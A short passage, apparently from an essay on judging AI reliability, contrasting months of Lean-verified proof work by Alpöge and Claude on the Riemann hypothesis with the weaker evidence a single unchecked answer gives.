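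The same details matter for proofs. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for months, using Lean to reject invalid steps. Their success is strong evidence of what a model can contribute under those conditions, but only weak evidence about whether a single unchecked answer to a simple question will be correct.
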